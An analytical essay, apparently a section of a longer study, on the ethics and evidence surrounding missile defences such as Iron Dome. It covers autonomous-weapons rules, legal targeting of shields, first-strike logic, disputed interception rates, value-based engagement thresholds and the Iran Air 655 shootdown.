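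Congress may also put the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee included this in a draft defence bill in June 2026. The draft would require operators to have a way to intervene and create a register of failures and near misses. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two thirds for the office that would have to test the systems.

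In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. Under these rules, a rocket interceptor would be restricted but legal. The same seems to be true of a missile that selects bombers, even though it kills their crews.

The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people does not separate attack from defence. A drone that hunts tanks for an invading army targets objects, while an automatic gun that protects a border post from intruders targets people. The Red Cross's approach does have an advantage, because inspectors can often tell from a system's sensors and software what it can target, but not whether its owner will fight a defensive war.

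In 2026, the United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that is based on loss of life instead. The wording that Lundgren and Wood quote makes no exception for defence, so it covers a missile that kills a bomber's crew and perhaps also a rocket interceptor, since its debris could kill people. Including interceptors in the definition would not outlaw them, but any later rule that relied on the definition would have to deal with them.

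Lundgren and Wood recommend a basic definition that covers both defensive and offensive systems, with further terms for particular uses. That makes sense if the same battery can defend and attack. Governments could then set stricter rules for attacks on people without first agreeing on which weapons are defensive.

### May an enemy attack the shield?

Under the laws of war, armies may attack only military objectives. An object counts as one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage. An ammunition depot normally meets both conditions and a school normally does not. Lawyers disagree about whether a missile defence that protects a town is a military objective.

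Richemond-Barak and Feinberg argue that such a system should not be a lawful target. If it were, an enemy could legally bomb it even if that killed nearby residents, as long as the deaths were not excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments also have a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians where they can, so they might have to move a battery away from the town it was protecting. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg would rather treat these systems as civil defence, a legal category that includes rescue services and public shelters.

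Existing law is probably less favourable to the defenders. The Red Cross's commentary on the rule treats all objects that armed forces use directly as military objectives, and soldiers usually operate missile defences. A battery could still be a lawful target even if civilians depend on it, just as enemy soldiers may lawfully attack a platoon that saves civilian lives by guarding a village. *Defenses* adds that Iron Dome also protects soldiers, and that Israel can deploy it specifically for that purpose.

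Richemond-Barak and Feinberg limit their proposal to systems that armies deploy to protect populated areas from indiscriminate fire. A Patriot battery could qualify when it guards a town but not when it guards troops. So although they call these systems "strictly defensive", their proposal depends on how people use them, much as Forge would expect.

This also makes the proposal hard to apply. If a launcher stands between a town and an airfield, an attacker may not know which it protects, and a defender would have an incentive to put legally protected launchers near airfields. A fair rule would need some visible proof that a battery protected only civilians. Armies would probably resist that, because they want to be free to move their batteries.

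Scholars also dispute how much force a well-defended country may use. Some argue that if a shield reduces the danger from rockets, its owner must accept tighter limits on striking back. *Defenses* warns that such limits could discourage governments from investing in shields. It also argues that a shield's effect on enemy civilians depends on whether defence and attack are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a country that can stop rockets has less need to bomb the places they come from. If they are complements, the shield lets the country attack more intensely because it has less to fear from retaliation.

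### Shields and nuclear first strikes

According to offence–defence theory in international relations, war is more likely when attacking has the advantage over defending. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg cite this theory in support of missile defences. In the standard counterexample, Cold War strategists feared that a missile shield could make nuclear war more likely.

The argument depends on when a country uses its shield. Suppose country A has 90 interceptors, each of which always stops one warhead, and country B has 1,000 warheads. If B launches them all, 910 get through, and the shield has hardly helped. But if A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's warheads on the ground, B has only 100 left to fire back, and the shield stops all but 10. A's shield is therefore far more useful if A starts the war than if B does.

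B's leaders can do the same calculation. In a crisis they might launch their missiles before A can destroy them, and in calmer times they might build more. A's shield could have these effects even if A built it only to protect its people.

This reasoning implies, oddly, that a shield around weapons can be safer for both populations than a shield around people. If A defends its missile silos, it keeps its ability to retaliate, which gives B a reason not to attack. If A defends its cities instead, it weakens B's ability to retaliate, which may tempt A to attack.

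In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let each side defend only its capital and one missile field. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. *Defenses* describes how the United States deployed its interceptors in North Dakota in October 1975 and shut them down within months, because they offered little protection for the money. By then a single Soviet missile could carry up to ten warheads as well as decoys. Fear of missile defences returned in 1983, when President Reagan proposed putting them in space. Soviet leaders worried that this might make the United States more tempted to strike first, although it was clear by 1987 that the defences would not work.

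Critics reply that no sensible government would start a nuclear war because it expected *only* ten warheads to hit its cities. Forge agrees that this reasoning is very strange, although he also takes the episode as evidence that nuclear defence is inseparable from nuclear offence. The reply is reassuring if leaders are calm and well informed, but less so in a crisis, because B may launch early if it merely suspects that A's leaders trust their shield.

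A perfect shield on both sides would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to build one. A limited shield against a small arsenal is more practical, and in 1999 Congress made such a shield American policy, with Iran and North Korea in mind. In the example, A's 90 interceptors would stop all ten of a third country's missiles without A striking first. But they would be just as useful in a first strike against B, so B would have reason to object even if A were worried only about the third country.

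Richemond-Barak and Feinberg reject the comparison between these shields and defences against short-range rockets. Neither superpower fired a nuclear weapon in battle during the Cold War, whereas armed groups have fired thousands of rockets at Israel. They are right about the nuclear part of the argument, because peace between the superpowers rested on each side's ability to destroy the other, and a system that stops short-range rockets does not threaten that kind of balance. But a government with less to fear from rockets may still be more willing to start or continue a war, and nothing in the interceptor's design prevents that.

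## Whether Iron Dome has protected lives

In 2021 the Democratic senator Bob Menendez told the US Senate that Iron Dome "saves lives, regardless of religion or ethnicity". Two years later the lawyer Dylan Saba argued in *Iron Dome Is Not a Defensive System*, published in Jewish Currents, that nobody who values Palestinian lives alongside Israeli ones can meaningfully call it life-saving. They disagree mostly about what Israeli governments do once rockets become less dangerous.

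Menendez thought the system protected Palestinians too, because it left time for talks. Moisés Naím made this case more fully in *Lifesaving Missiles* (2012), after an eight-day war between Israel and Hamas that November. He argued that if Hamas's rockets had killed 1,000 or 3,000 people in Tel Aviv and other cities, Israel would have invaded Gaza, as any other country would have. Soldiers would have fought from house to house in one of the most densely populated places in the world. In his view, Iron Dome prevented that invasion and so saved thousands of people in Gaza.

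Critics think this protection makes Israel more willing to fight and less willing to negotiate. The analyst Nathan Thrall told Saba that Iron Dome "lowers the perceived cost to Israel of escalating or extending or initiating attacks". Saba adds that a government whose citizens rarely die in its wars faces no political consequences for them and has little reason to negotiate. Khaled Elgindy of the Middle East Institute, whom Saba also quotes, thinks the system has probably led to more Palestinian deaths by letting Israel put off a political settlement indefinitely. According to the UN figures in Saba's article, 2,774 Palestinian civilians in Gaza had died in the conflict since the start of 2008, while Palestinian militants had killed 30 Israeli civilians.

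Saba accepts that Iron Dome can stop the vast majority of the rockets from Gaza, and Naím accepts that many people in Gaza died in 2012. Judging between them requires knowing how many rockets the system stops, how many deaths that prevents, and whether it makes governments more or less likely to attack. There is plenty of evidence about rockets, less about deaths, and very little about governments' decisions.

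### Counting interceptions

According to official Israeli figures, Iron Dome destroyed about 85 per cent of the rockets it engaged in 2012 and at least 90 per cent in the longer war of 2014. *From Cast Lead to Protective Edge* (Cohen, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of the Gaza wars for the US Army, reports that nobody has independently verified these rates.

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the true success rate at about 5 per cent. To make a rocket harmless, an interceptor has to destroy its warhead. Postol studied photographs and videos of interceptions and concluded that the interceptors usually hit the back of the rocket, which would leave the warhead to fall and explode. Richard Lloyd, a weapons scientist who analysed videos in a different way, estimated that the rate was about half the official figure. Supporters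 reply that amateur footage is too poor to show what happened to a warhead.

Counts of rockets that landed are another check. For 2012 the Israeli military reported 421 interceptions and 58 hits on populated areas. By that count, Iron Dome stopped 421 of 479 dangerous rockets, or 88 per cent. Israeli police reports suggested as many as 109 hits, which would lower the rate to 421 of 530, or 79 per cent. The rate depends heavily on what is counted as a hit on a populated area, and the police may have used a wider definition, so the gap does not prove that the military exaggerated.

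Later figures are higher still. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* reports a claimed success rate of 97 per cent against rockets that Islamic Jihad fired over one weekend. About 17 per cent of the rockets failed or fell inside Gaza, and about 40 per cent of the rest, or a third of all those launched, threatened populated areas. If 3 per cent of that third got through, about one in every hundred rockets launched hit a populated area.

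### From rockets to deaths

RAND's *The Grim Lessons of 'Protective Edge'* (2014) compares the number of rockets and mortar shells fired from Gaza with the number of Israeli civilian casualties, here evidently meaning deaths. The ratio was 187 to one in the war of 2008–09, before Israel had Iron Dome, then 301 to one in 2012 and 652 to one in 2014. Interceptors may not account for all of this improvement, because Israel was also building shelters and improving its sirens. It increased its warning zones from 25 in 2006, when each alarm covered a huge area, to 248 by 2015.

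The operations researcher Michael Armstrong, who wrote *Iron Dome* and a longer journal study of the same wars, found a way to separate the two causes. Interceptors protect buildings as well as people, while sirens and shelters protect mainly people. Interceptors alone should therefore have reduced property damage and casualties (people killed or wounded) per rocket by about the same proportion, whereas better shelters alone should have reduced casualties and left property damage much the same. To test this, Armstrong compared insurance claims with casualties.

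| For every 100 rockets that reached Israel | 2008–09 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for damaged property | 239 | 290 | 116 |
| People killed or wounded | 23 | 18 | 3 |

After adjusting for the larger warheads used in 2014, Armstrong found that damage claims per rocket had fallen by 59 per cent since 2008–09, a fall he attributes to interceptors. Casualties per rocket had fallen by 90 per cent. Interception alone would have left 41 per cent of the earlier casualties per rocket, but only about 10 per cent remained, so better shelters and warnings must have prevented about three quarters of the casualties that interception did not (0.10 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.25 remained). Using both 2008–09 and Hezbollah's 2006 rocket attacks from Lebanon as baselines, he estimates that Iron Dome stopped between 59 and 75 per cent of all dangerous rockets in 2014.

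That is lower than the official 90 per cent, partly because it includes rockets heading for places that no battery covered. It is still far too high for Postol to be right about 2014. In 2012, however, damage claims per rocket were higher than before Israel had the system, so Armstrong estimates that Iron Dome stopped less than a third of dangerous rockets that year, and perhaps hardly any. Lloyd's estimate is therefore plausible for the 2012 war, after which Naím praised Iron Dome for saving thousands.

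Iron Dome has prevented fewer deaths than most of the rhetoric suggests. Armstrong counts 85 rocket casualties in 2014, including two deaths, and estimates that interceptors prevented between 122 and 250 more casualties. If interceptors reduced deaths in the same proportion as injuries, they saved between three and six lives in that war. The figure would be much larger in a country without shelters. Armstrong calculates that without civil defences, interceptors or air strikes on rocket stores, Israel might have had about 4,500 rocket casualties in 2014. Most of those people would have been wounded rather than killed, and the estimate assumes the absence of all three measures, not just Iron Dome.

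A single rocket can change such averages substantially. By Cohen and colleagues' count, rockets killed six Israeli civilians in 2012. Three of them died in one strike on the town of Kiryat Malachi. An interceptor that stops a rocket heading for a full classroom saves more people than the average suggests, so Iron Dome may have greatly reduced the risk of a disaster even if it saved few lives in a typical week. Survival also depends heavily on sirens, as the deaths in 2014 illustrate. According to Cohen and colleagues, one victim was in a remote area that Iron Dome did not cover, and the other was a Thai worker who did not understand the warning.

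Naím imagines 1,000 or 3,000 Israeli deaths, which is hard to reconcile with earlier wars. In 2006 Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets and killed 44 Israeli civilians, roughly one for every 90 rockets. At that rate, the 1,506 rockets of 2012 would have killed about 17 people. His argument could still hold, because Israel invaded Gaza in January 2009 after losing far fewer people than that to rockets. The number of deaths that would lead a government to invade depends on politics and may be quite low.

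Attackers have also adapted. *Defenses* reports that the number of rockets from Gaza rose in every large clash after Israel deployed Iron Dome, and that Hamas turned to tunnels under the border. Fighters who came through them killed eleven Israeli soldiers in 2014. Hamas also fired more mortars at villages and army camps close to Gaza, since Iron Dome has little time to stop a shell with a range of less than four kilometres. A count of the lives Iron Dome saved from rockets should subtract the deaths from methods that Hamas adopted because of it, but nobody knows how many of those deaths Hamas would have caused anyway.

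### The Iranian attacks

Iran's attacks on Israel since 2024 have mainly tested systems other than Iron Dome, though they are often cited as proof that it works. In April 2024, according to the Washington Institute, two American destroyers shot down about half a dozen missiles, and American forces in Iraq used at least one Patriot battery. Israel appears to have used all its missile defences, of which Iron Dome has the shortest range.

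*The Twelve-Day War* (Payne, 2025) argues that the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran would have destroyed far more lives and property without Israel's layered defences. This is very likely, since Iran was firing large missiles at cities and a single one can destroy a block of flats. But the argument is about all the layers together, so it does not show how much Iron Dome contributed. *Why Giving Israel Defensive Weapons Is Completely Justified Under Humanitarian Law* (Levin) says that Iran fired cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, at Israeli cities during the more recent war. A defence has to destroy a cluster warhead before it opens, so high interception rates against unguided rockets from Gaza do not show how well Israel can stop such warheads.

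### Before and after 2011

Israel deployed the first Iron Dome battery in 2011. Both sides of the argument compare the wars before that date with the wars after it and reach opposite conclusions.

Mandel (2026), in *No, the Iron Dome Doesn't Make Israel More Aggressive*, thinks Israel's record since 2008 settles the question. Israel had no Iron Dome in 2008 and responded to rockets with a ground invasion. In 2012 it had the system and relied on air strikes. It invaded in 2014, which Mandel attributes to tunnels, but did not invade in 2021. Mandel adds that the war that began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked southern Israel, was not about rockets.

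Saba, writing before that attack, looked at the same wars and counted one ground invasion before Iron Dome and one after it, which was longer and killed more people. He also listed the air campaigns of 2012 and 2021 and smaller ones in 2022 and 2023, which Mandel's test either treats as restraint or leaves out.

Neither comparison can show what effect Iron Dome had. Israel fought only one large war in Gaza between its withdrawal in 2005 and the deployment of the first battery, so the "before" group is a single unusual war. Much else also changed between the wars. Hamas acquired rockets that could reach Tel Aviv, and Egypt had three different governments between 2008 and 2014. Casualties per rocket were already falling before Iron Dome existed. Mandel also has to attribute two of the invasions to other causes. He may be right about those causes, but a pattern is weak evidence if it depends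 on setting aside the cases that do not fit.

Mandel and Saba also measure different things. Mandel asks whether Israel sends in ground troops, while Thrall's claim covers starting, extending and escalating attacks of any kind. Iron Dome could make invasions rarer and bombing campaigns more common, in which case both would be right.

### The price of attacking

A calculation shows how the same shield could encourage some attacks and discourage others. Suppose ministers expect rockets to kill ten Israelis over the next year if Israel holds its fire, and thirty if it attacks, because Hamas will retaliate. Attacking would then lead to twenty more deaths. Following Thrall's argument, a shield that stops 90 per cent of rockets reduces the expected deaths to one and three, so attacking would lead to only two more.

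Naím argues that a shield weakens the case for a ground invasion. Suppose that, without one, rockets would kill thirty Israelis if ministers held their fire but only ten if they sent troops to seize the launch sites. Invading would then save twenty lives. If a shield reduced that number to two, the case for invading would nearly disappear.

Let *H* be the number of Israelis whom rockets would kill if the government held its fire, and *A* the number if it attacked. In both cases, a shield that stops a share *s* of the rockets reduces the difference from *A* − *H* to (1 − *s*)(*A* − *H*). Whether rocket deaths favored attacking or holding fire, they then count for less in the decision relative to other considerations, such as the lives of soldiers, pressure from allies, the wish to win an election and concern for people in Gaza. This explains why interceptors can replace attacks in some circumstances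 and make them easier in others, as *Defenses* argues.

The best evidence about Israel's decisions comes from Cohen and colleagues, who interviewed Israeli officers and analysts. In 2012 Israel called up 57,000 reservists and massed troops on the border but did not invade. One reason was that Iron Dome was keeping Israeli deaths low. But the air force had also destroyed most of Hamas's longest-range rockets, Egypt was close to arranging a ceasefire, and ministers feared that an invasion would lead Egypt to cancel its peace treaty with Israel. Naím's claim that Iron Dome prevented an invasion is therefore too simple, though the system probably helped prevent one.

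In a RAND study, Cohen and colleagues conclude that Iron Dome relieved the pressure on Israeli leaders for quick results in the 2014 war, which lasted about fifty days, so troops did not have to occupy every possible launch site. They write that the system "likely saved Palestinian civilian lives" by limiting the ground operation, but they also conclude that it makes wars last longer. One Israeli analyst told them that there was "no harm to Israel, so no need to stop the campaign". Saba cites the study's finding about longer wars but leaves out the smaller ground operation, while Iron Dome's supporters tend to mention the smaller operation and leave out the longer wars.

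Two other episodes fit Thrall's view. Some of the people Cohen and colleagues interviewed thought Israel accepted the 2012 ceasefire quickly because it was running out of interceptors. In May 2023, a rocket killed an Israeli in Rehovot after Iron Dome apparently malfunctioned, and ceasefire talks that had reportedly stalled began to make progress the next day. Saba says only that the death may have hastened the ceasefire, and one case can't support a stronger claim. If both suspicions are correct, Israel was more willing to stop fighting when its protection seemed weaker.

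Iron Dome's effect on the length and scale of wars matters far more than the number of rockets it stopped. Cohen and colleagues cite a UN estimate that the 2014 war killed 1,489 Palestinian civilians, or about 30 a day. Israel's own estimate of 761 gives about 15 a day. If interceptors saved three to six Israelis from rockets, then one extra day of average fighting would have killed more civilians than the interceptors directly saved. Preventing one large invasion could likewise save hundreds or thousands. Whether Iron Dome has saved lives overall depends almost entirely on how it changed Israeli policy, which nobody has measured well.

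### A statistical test, and its limits

*Deterrence Through Response Curves* (Berman, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring whether Iron Dome has protected lives. It uses UN security reports to reconstruct 1,266 episodes of violence between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017. A typical episode lasted a day or two and was followed by about eight quiet days. Each episode killed an average of 0.9 people in Gaza and 0.02 in Israel.

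From these episodes they estimated a *response curve* for each side, which gives the damage that side tends to inflict after suffering a given amount. Suppose each side inflicts one unit of damage even when unprovoked, and adds half of whatever it has just suffered. A large attack then leads to smaller and smaller replies until each side inflicts two units, the solution to *D* = 1 + *D*/2. In the real data, Berman and colleagues also found that large attacks led to smaller ones and that the stable level of violence was above zero.

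If Iron Dome discouraged militants, the Gazan curve should have moved down after 2011. In a draft from April 2024 it did not, although Israel's major military operations did lower it. But in the abstract of another 2024 version, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Berman and colleagues report that missile defence made the Gazan response less aggressive, as their theory predicted. Since the same research team got both answers from the same conflict, the result probably depends on details of the method, and neither side should rely on it.

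Both results are also about militants in Gaza, while the critics' complaint is about Israel. The estimates leave out the three major operations, in which most of the deaths occurred. An earlier check in the draft, reported without figures, found that rockets had not become less lethal after Israel introduced Iron Dome. But the dataset averages 0.02 Israeli deaths per episode, or about 25 in total, which is too few to detect anything but a very large change. More generally, *From Iron to Gold* (2026), a conference paper on American missile defence, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how adversaries respond in practice than to whether such defences undermine deterrence.

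### Paying for the shield

In September 2021, after a war in Gaza that May, the US House of Representatives voted 420 to 9 to give Israel another $1 billion for Iron Dome. Eight of the nine who voted against it were Democrats. Saba reports that they objected mainly to giving Israel any military aid without conditions on Palestinian human rights. Betty McCollum, a prominent supporter of Palestinian rights, voted for the bill because it was "intended to save lives". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted "present", neither for nor against.

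By 2026 more Democrats wanted to end military aid to Israel, and they had to decide whether to make an exception for interceptors. Congressman Ro Khanna would end the aid but exempt Iron Dome. Craig Mokhiber, a former UN human rights lawyer, replied that anyone who hands a shield to a man massacring people with a sword is complicit. Levin thinks the analogy is wrong about whom the shield protects, since Iron Dome mainly protects the innocent people around the man with the sword. Civilians do not lose their right to protection because of what their government does.

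Levin is right about that, but his correction does not refute Mokhiber's point, because protecting bystanders can still make it easier for Israel to keep fighting. Levin answers with a rule adapted from the laws of war. Armies must weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians, so he argues that donors should weigh the protection a system gives civilians against its military benefits. This is a sensible test, but a donor who applies it fairly must also count the civilians Israel kills in operations that Iron Dome made easier. Levin assumes that the balance favours Iron Dome. He adds that Israelis who feel safe from rockets may take more risks for peace. That is possible, but they may also see no need to, as Elgindy fears.

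*Iron Dome and the Leveraging of Civilian Death* (2026), a blog post, objects to the critics' argument because removing the system could make Israel more cautious only by exposing Israeli civilians to rockets. The post accepts that the critics hope for fewer deaths overall, but rejects using danger to civilians as leverage. It also questions whether Israel would become more cautious. A country that feels vulnerable may strike first at a threat that a well-defended country would tolerate, and Israel became far more aggressive after it failed to protect its people from the attack of 7 October 2023.

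That example is good evidence that vulnerability does not always produce restraint. It is weaker evidence about Iron Dome, because gunmen killing people in their homes may provoke a country more than rockets do. A critic could also say that the United States can refuse to pay for interceptors without exposing people to rockets, since Israel could pay for them itself. That is a reasonable argument about the American budget, but a critic who makes it has to give up the hope that refusing will change Israel's behaviour. If Israel buys the same interceptors, its citizens are just as safe and it can attack with no more risk to their lives.

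### Whose deaths count

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to its own citizens can call Iron Dome life-saving if it saves Israelis and leaves Palestinians no worse off. Saba counts every life equally, so for him it is life-saving only if it reduces total deaths. Menendez and Naím accept Saba's standard, at least in public, since they claim the system saves people on both sides. Better evidence could therefore, in principle, resolve their disagreement with him.

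The gap between Israeli and Palestinian deaths cannot show whether Iron Dome has protected lives. In *Iron Dome and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, Aviv Yeini compares six Israeli civilian deaths in 2014 with about 1,462 in Gaza, as counted by a UN inquiry, and observes that many people treated the gap as proof that Israel had used too much force. She rejects this reasoning because a defence that saves Israelis widens the gap without killing anyone in Gaza. If Iron Dome had failed and 500 more Israelis had died, the gap would have narrowed without making anyone in Gaza safer.

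Her point is sound, but the philosopher Frances Kamm has a better argument for limiting force. As *Defenses* explains, Kamm compares the number of Israelis an attack on Gaza would save with the number of Gazan civilians it would kill. When Iron Dome already stops most rockets, an attack saves fewer Israelis, so it can justify fewer deaths. Suppose an air strike on a rocket store would save ten Israelis without Iron Dome and one with it. A strike that kills five civilians might be proportionate in the first case but not the second. On this view, each interceptor should make Israel more restrained. Critics complain that Iron Dome has often had the opposite effect. Defenders of Israel reply that the system is imperfect and that a state may also fight to prevent future attacks, so counting only the one Israeli saved in the example leaves out part of what the strike would achieve.

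### What the accounts of embodied value imply

Pitt, who thinks only people have values, could accept all of this evidence without changing his mind. In his view, ministers chose whether to invade and voters tolerated long wars, and Iron Dome was one of the circumstances in which they chose. His view has some support, because Israel had the same type of interceptor in 2012, when it held back its troops, and in 2014, when it fought for fifty days.

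On van de Poel's account, the 2014 figures support the claim that Iron Dome embodies the protection of Israeli residents. The system stopped most of the dangerous rockets because of its design, and the account sets no minimum, so saving a few lives is enough. But Cohen and colleagues report that its developers first meant it to protect bases, ports and power stations, and that Israel extended it to towns when residents and local politicians demanded it. Israeli planners also worried that rockets could stop the air force from taking off. To the extent that people designed and deployed the batteries to keep aircraft flying, the system embodies the ability to attack as well as the protection of civilians. McCollum mentioned only one of these intended values when she explained her vote by saying the money was "intended to save lives".

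There is no good evidence that anyone designed Iron Dome to prolong wars or postpone a settlement, so van de Poel would count these effects as part of the value that its use realises, not as a disvalue that it embodies. He thinks people who learn of a systematic harm have a duty to redesign the system, but engineers could not remove this harm, because any interceptor that saves lives also reduces the pressure to stop fighting, as does a concrete shelter. Remedies would have to come from outside the hardware, such as conditions on aid.

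Klenk's account includes the harm more easily. Iron Dome lets a government fight with less harm to its own citizens, and there is reason to oppose that ability when the government is likely to use it badly. The weapon therefore has a negative value alongside the positive one, whatever its designers wanted. Shelters have some of this negative value too, but less, because people in shelters cannot work and a country cannot live underground for fifty days. Heyndels would look at what most uses of the system have contributed to, but there is too little evidence about Israeli policy to give him a clear answer.

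The harm comes partly from Iron Dome and partly from the government that uses it. Iron Dome makes fighting less dangerous for the country it protects, and would do so under any government. The decision to use that safety to prolong a war or avoid negotiating belongs to ministers, who could have used it to stop fighting earlier.

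## How a value becomes a rule for when to fire

Before an air defence battery can act on the aim of protecting lives, people have to turn that aim into map boundaries, waiting times and probabilities that a computer can use. In doing so, they decide whose deaths to prevent and at what risk to others.

Van de Poel, who also defends the design account of embodied value, describes a method for this translation in *Design for values* (2024). The method uses a *values hierarchy*, with general values at the top, norms for a particular setting below them, and at the bottom, design requirements that engineers can build and test. For example, an architect who values beauty might adopt the norm of following the classical tradition, and then work out requirements for the columns.

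Designers first have to decide what the value means. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, but if it means control, the app should let users choose who sees their data. "Protecting lives" could also mean different things, such as the fewest deaths on all sides, the fewest deaths in the defended town, or never killing a bystander. A weapon built for one of these aims might fail the others.

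Suppose the designers choose the fewest deaths on all sides. For a battery near a town, the lower levels might look like this, with invented figures:

| Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Stop rockets that are heading for people | Engage any rocket predicted to land within 200 metres of a home |
| Do not shoot down harmless aircraft | Fire only if the probability of an attack is above a set figure |
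| Do not kill people with debris | Intercept over empty ground if the software can find a way to do so |
| Be able to protect the town next week | Keep eight interceptors in reserve |

The value of life does not imply the exact figures in the right-hand column, such as 200 metres rather than 300. Designers can still test each step by asking whether the norm is a fitting response to the value and whether obeying it is enough to uphold that value. The first norm is not enough, because a battery could obey it and still shoot down an airliner.

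An auditor can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up. An auditor who asks why the system holds eight interceptors in reserve will learn that the reserve protects people next week by leaving people under fire tonight with less protection. The designers may never have put that trade-off into words.

Norms can also conflict. Asking an aircraft to identify itself a second time makes a mistake less likely, but it takes seconds that the interceptor may need. Van de Poel lists four ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can put both values on one scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, specify one of the values differently, or invent something that removes the conflict, such as a safe corridor for returning aircraft. Designers usually use the first method to set an engagement threshold, which is how sure a system must be that an object is a threat before it fires.

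### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a radar picks up an approaching object and the crew has one chance to fire. The object is an attack with probability *p* and a harmless aircraft with probability 1 − *p*. Shooting down a harmless aircraft causes *F* deaths, and missing a real attack causes *M* deaths.

If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *pM*. Firing is better when

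(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), so the crew should fire when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the harmless aircraft is an airliner carrying 300 people and the attack would kill 100, the threshold is 300/400, or 0.75. If the attack would kill 1,200, the threshold falls to 300/1,500, or 0.2. If an object is equally likely to be the airliner or the attacker, firing leads to 150 expected deaths in both cases. Holding fire leads to 50 expected deaths in the first case and 600 in the second, so the first crew should wait and the second should fire, even though their radars show the same thing.

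*M* can rise from 100 to 1,200 in two ways. The attack may threaten more people, which is a fact about the target, or it may threaten the same 100 people while the army counts each of them as heavily as twelve airline passengers. Two batteries with identical radars and missiles could therefore weigh lives very differently, and the only difference between them would be a number in the software.

An auditor can partly reverse the calculation. A threshold of 0.2 implies that *M* is four times *F*, so whoever set it treated a missed attack as four times as bad as a mistaken shot. To tell whether this ratio reflects the size of the target or a preference for some lives over others, the auditor also needs to know how many people the designers thought were at risk. This assumes the designers chose the threshold by weighing the two harms and did not just copy it from an older system.

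The formula assumes that the interceptor always hits. If it hits attackers with probability *q* and harmless aircraft with probability *r*, the threshold becomes *rF*/(*rF* + *qM*). The probabilities cancel out if they are equal, but an airliner is usually easier to hit than a missile. With *r* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.75 to about 0.82. The formula also ignores debris, the need to save interceptors, and everything that matters besides deaths.

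The formula also leaves out waiting. A crew that can spare ten seconds may learn what the object is, which can be better than either firing or giving up the shot. The formula doesn't account for errors in *p* either, and a system that overestimates *p* will fire too often even with a carefully chosen threshold.

The most disputed assumption is the moral one that killing passengers is no worse than failing to save the victims of a missed attack. Many people think killing is worse. Someone who thinks it is four times worse can multiply *F* by four, which raises the threshold in the second example from 0.2 to 0.5. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take large risks with passengers' lives, whatever the benefit, would reject the single scale and set a minimum, such as never firing below 0.9. Both positions are easy to program, but there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

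### One interceptor left

A battery may have to choose whom to protect even when an attack is certainly under way. Suppose it has one interceptor left and two rockets are coming. One would kill 20 soldiers at a base, and the other would kill 15 civilians in a street.

Software that counts every life equally will defend the base. If it gives each civilian a weight *w* and each soldier a weight of 1, it will defend the street when 15*w* > 20, or when *w* is more than about 1.33. An army could argue for a higher weight because soldiers accept risks so that civilians do not have to. It could also argue for a lower one because the soldiers at the base might protect hundreds of people the next day.

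The software might defend the street even if it values every life equally. If the interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rocket heading for the base and an 80 per cent chance of stopping the one heading for the street, it would save 10 soldiers or 12 civilians on average. So an observer who sees the battery defend the street cannot infer that its designers put civilians first. The observer would have to see the weights, or test the software with equal chances of stopping each rocket.

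Somebody has to make this choice before the attack, because the crew will have only seconds. A program that leaves out the weights and engages the nearest rocket still determines who lives, but it does so by distance, without regard to the lives at risk.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Militaries seldom publish their thresholds, but accident investigations show much about how people made the equivalent choices. Some of these choices are in the settings, meaning the software, displays and maps in place before an engagement, and others are in procedures, such as orders, training and staffing. Human error is separate from both and means that somebody misread the equipment or failed to follow the procedure.

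On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner.

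The clearest value choice was in the procedure, which treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise. Under the rules loosened after the attack on the *Stark*, the crew first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". Sailors soon misidentified it as an F-14 fighter, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this probably made little difference. Without that mistake, the aircraft would have kept its first label, and Captain Will Rogers would have had to treat it as he would an F-14.

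That is a very low threshold for an area with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. If every life counts equally and an attack would kill 37 people, as the one on the *Stark* did, a captain who might be firing at an airliner with 290 people on board should be at least 89 per cent sure that the aircraft is attacking (290/327). If an attack might kill 300 of the crew, the figure falls to about 49 per cent. Rogers also had reasons to think this flight was more dangerous than most. It was heading towards his ship during a gun battle, it did not answer repeated warnings, and Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a clash in April.

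Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wanted to go further and tell Iran that the US Navy would regard any aircraft flying to or from Iran over the Gulf as suspect. His superior rejected the recommendation because civil aviation channels were already dealing with the matter. The warning would at least have made the presumption public, so airlines could have planned around it.

Human error made things worse. A sailor tracking the Airbus left his identification equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he attached it to the airliner. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's data showed it climbing. The officer who passed this on to Rogers did not check the display in front of him. Medical officers who advised the investigation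 suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously fit the evidence to what they expect. The general who reviewed the findings thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it.

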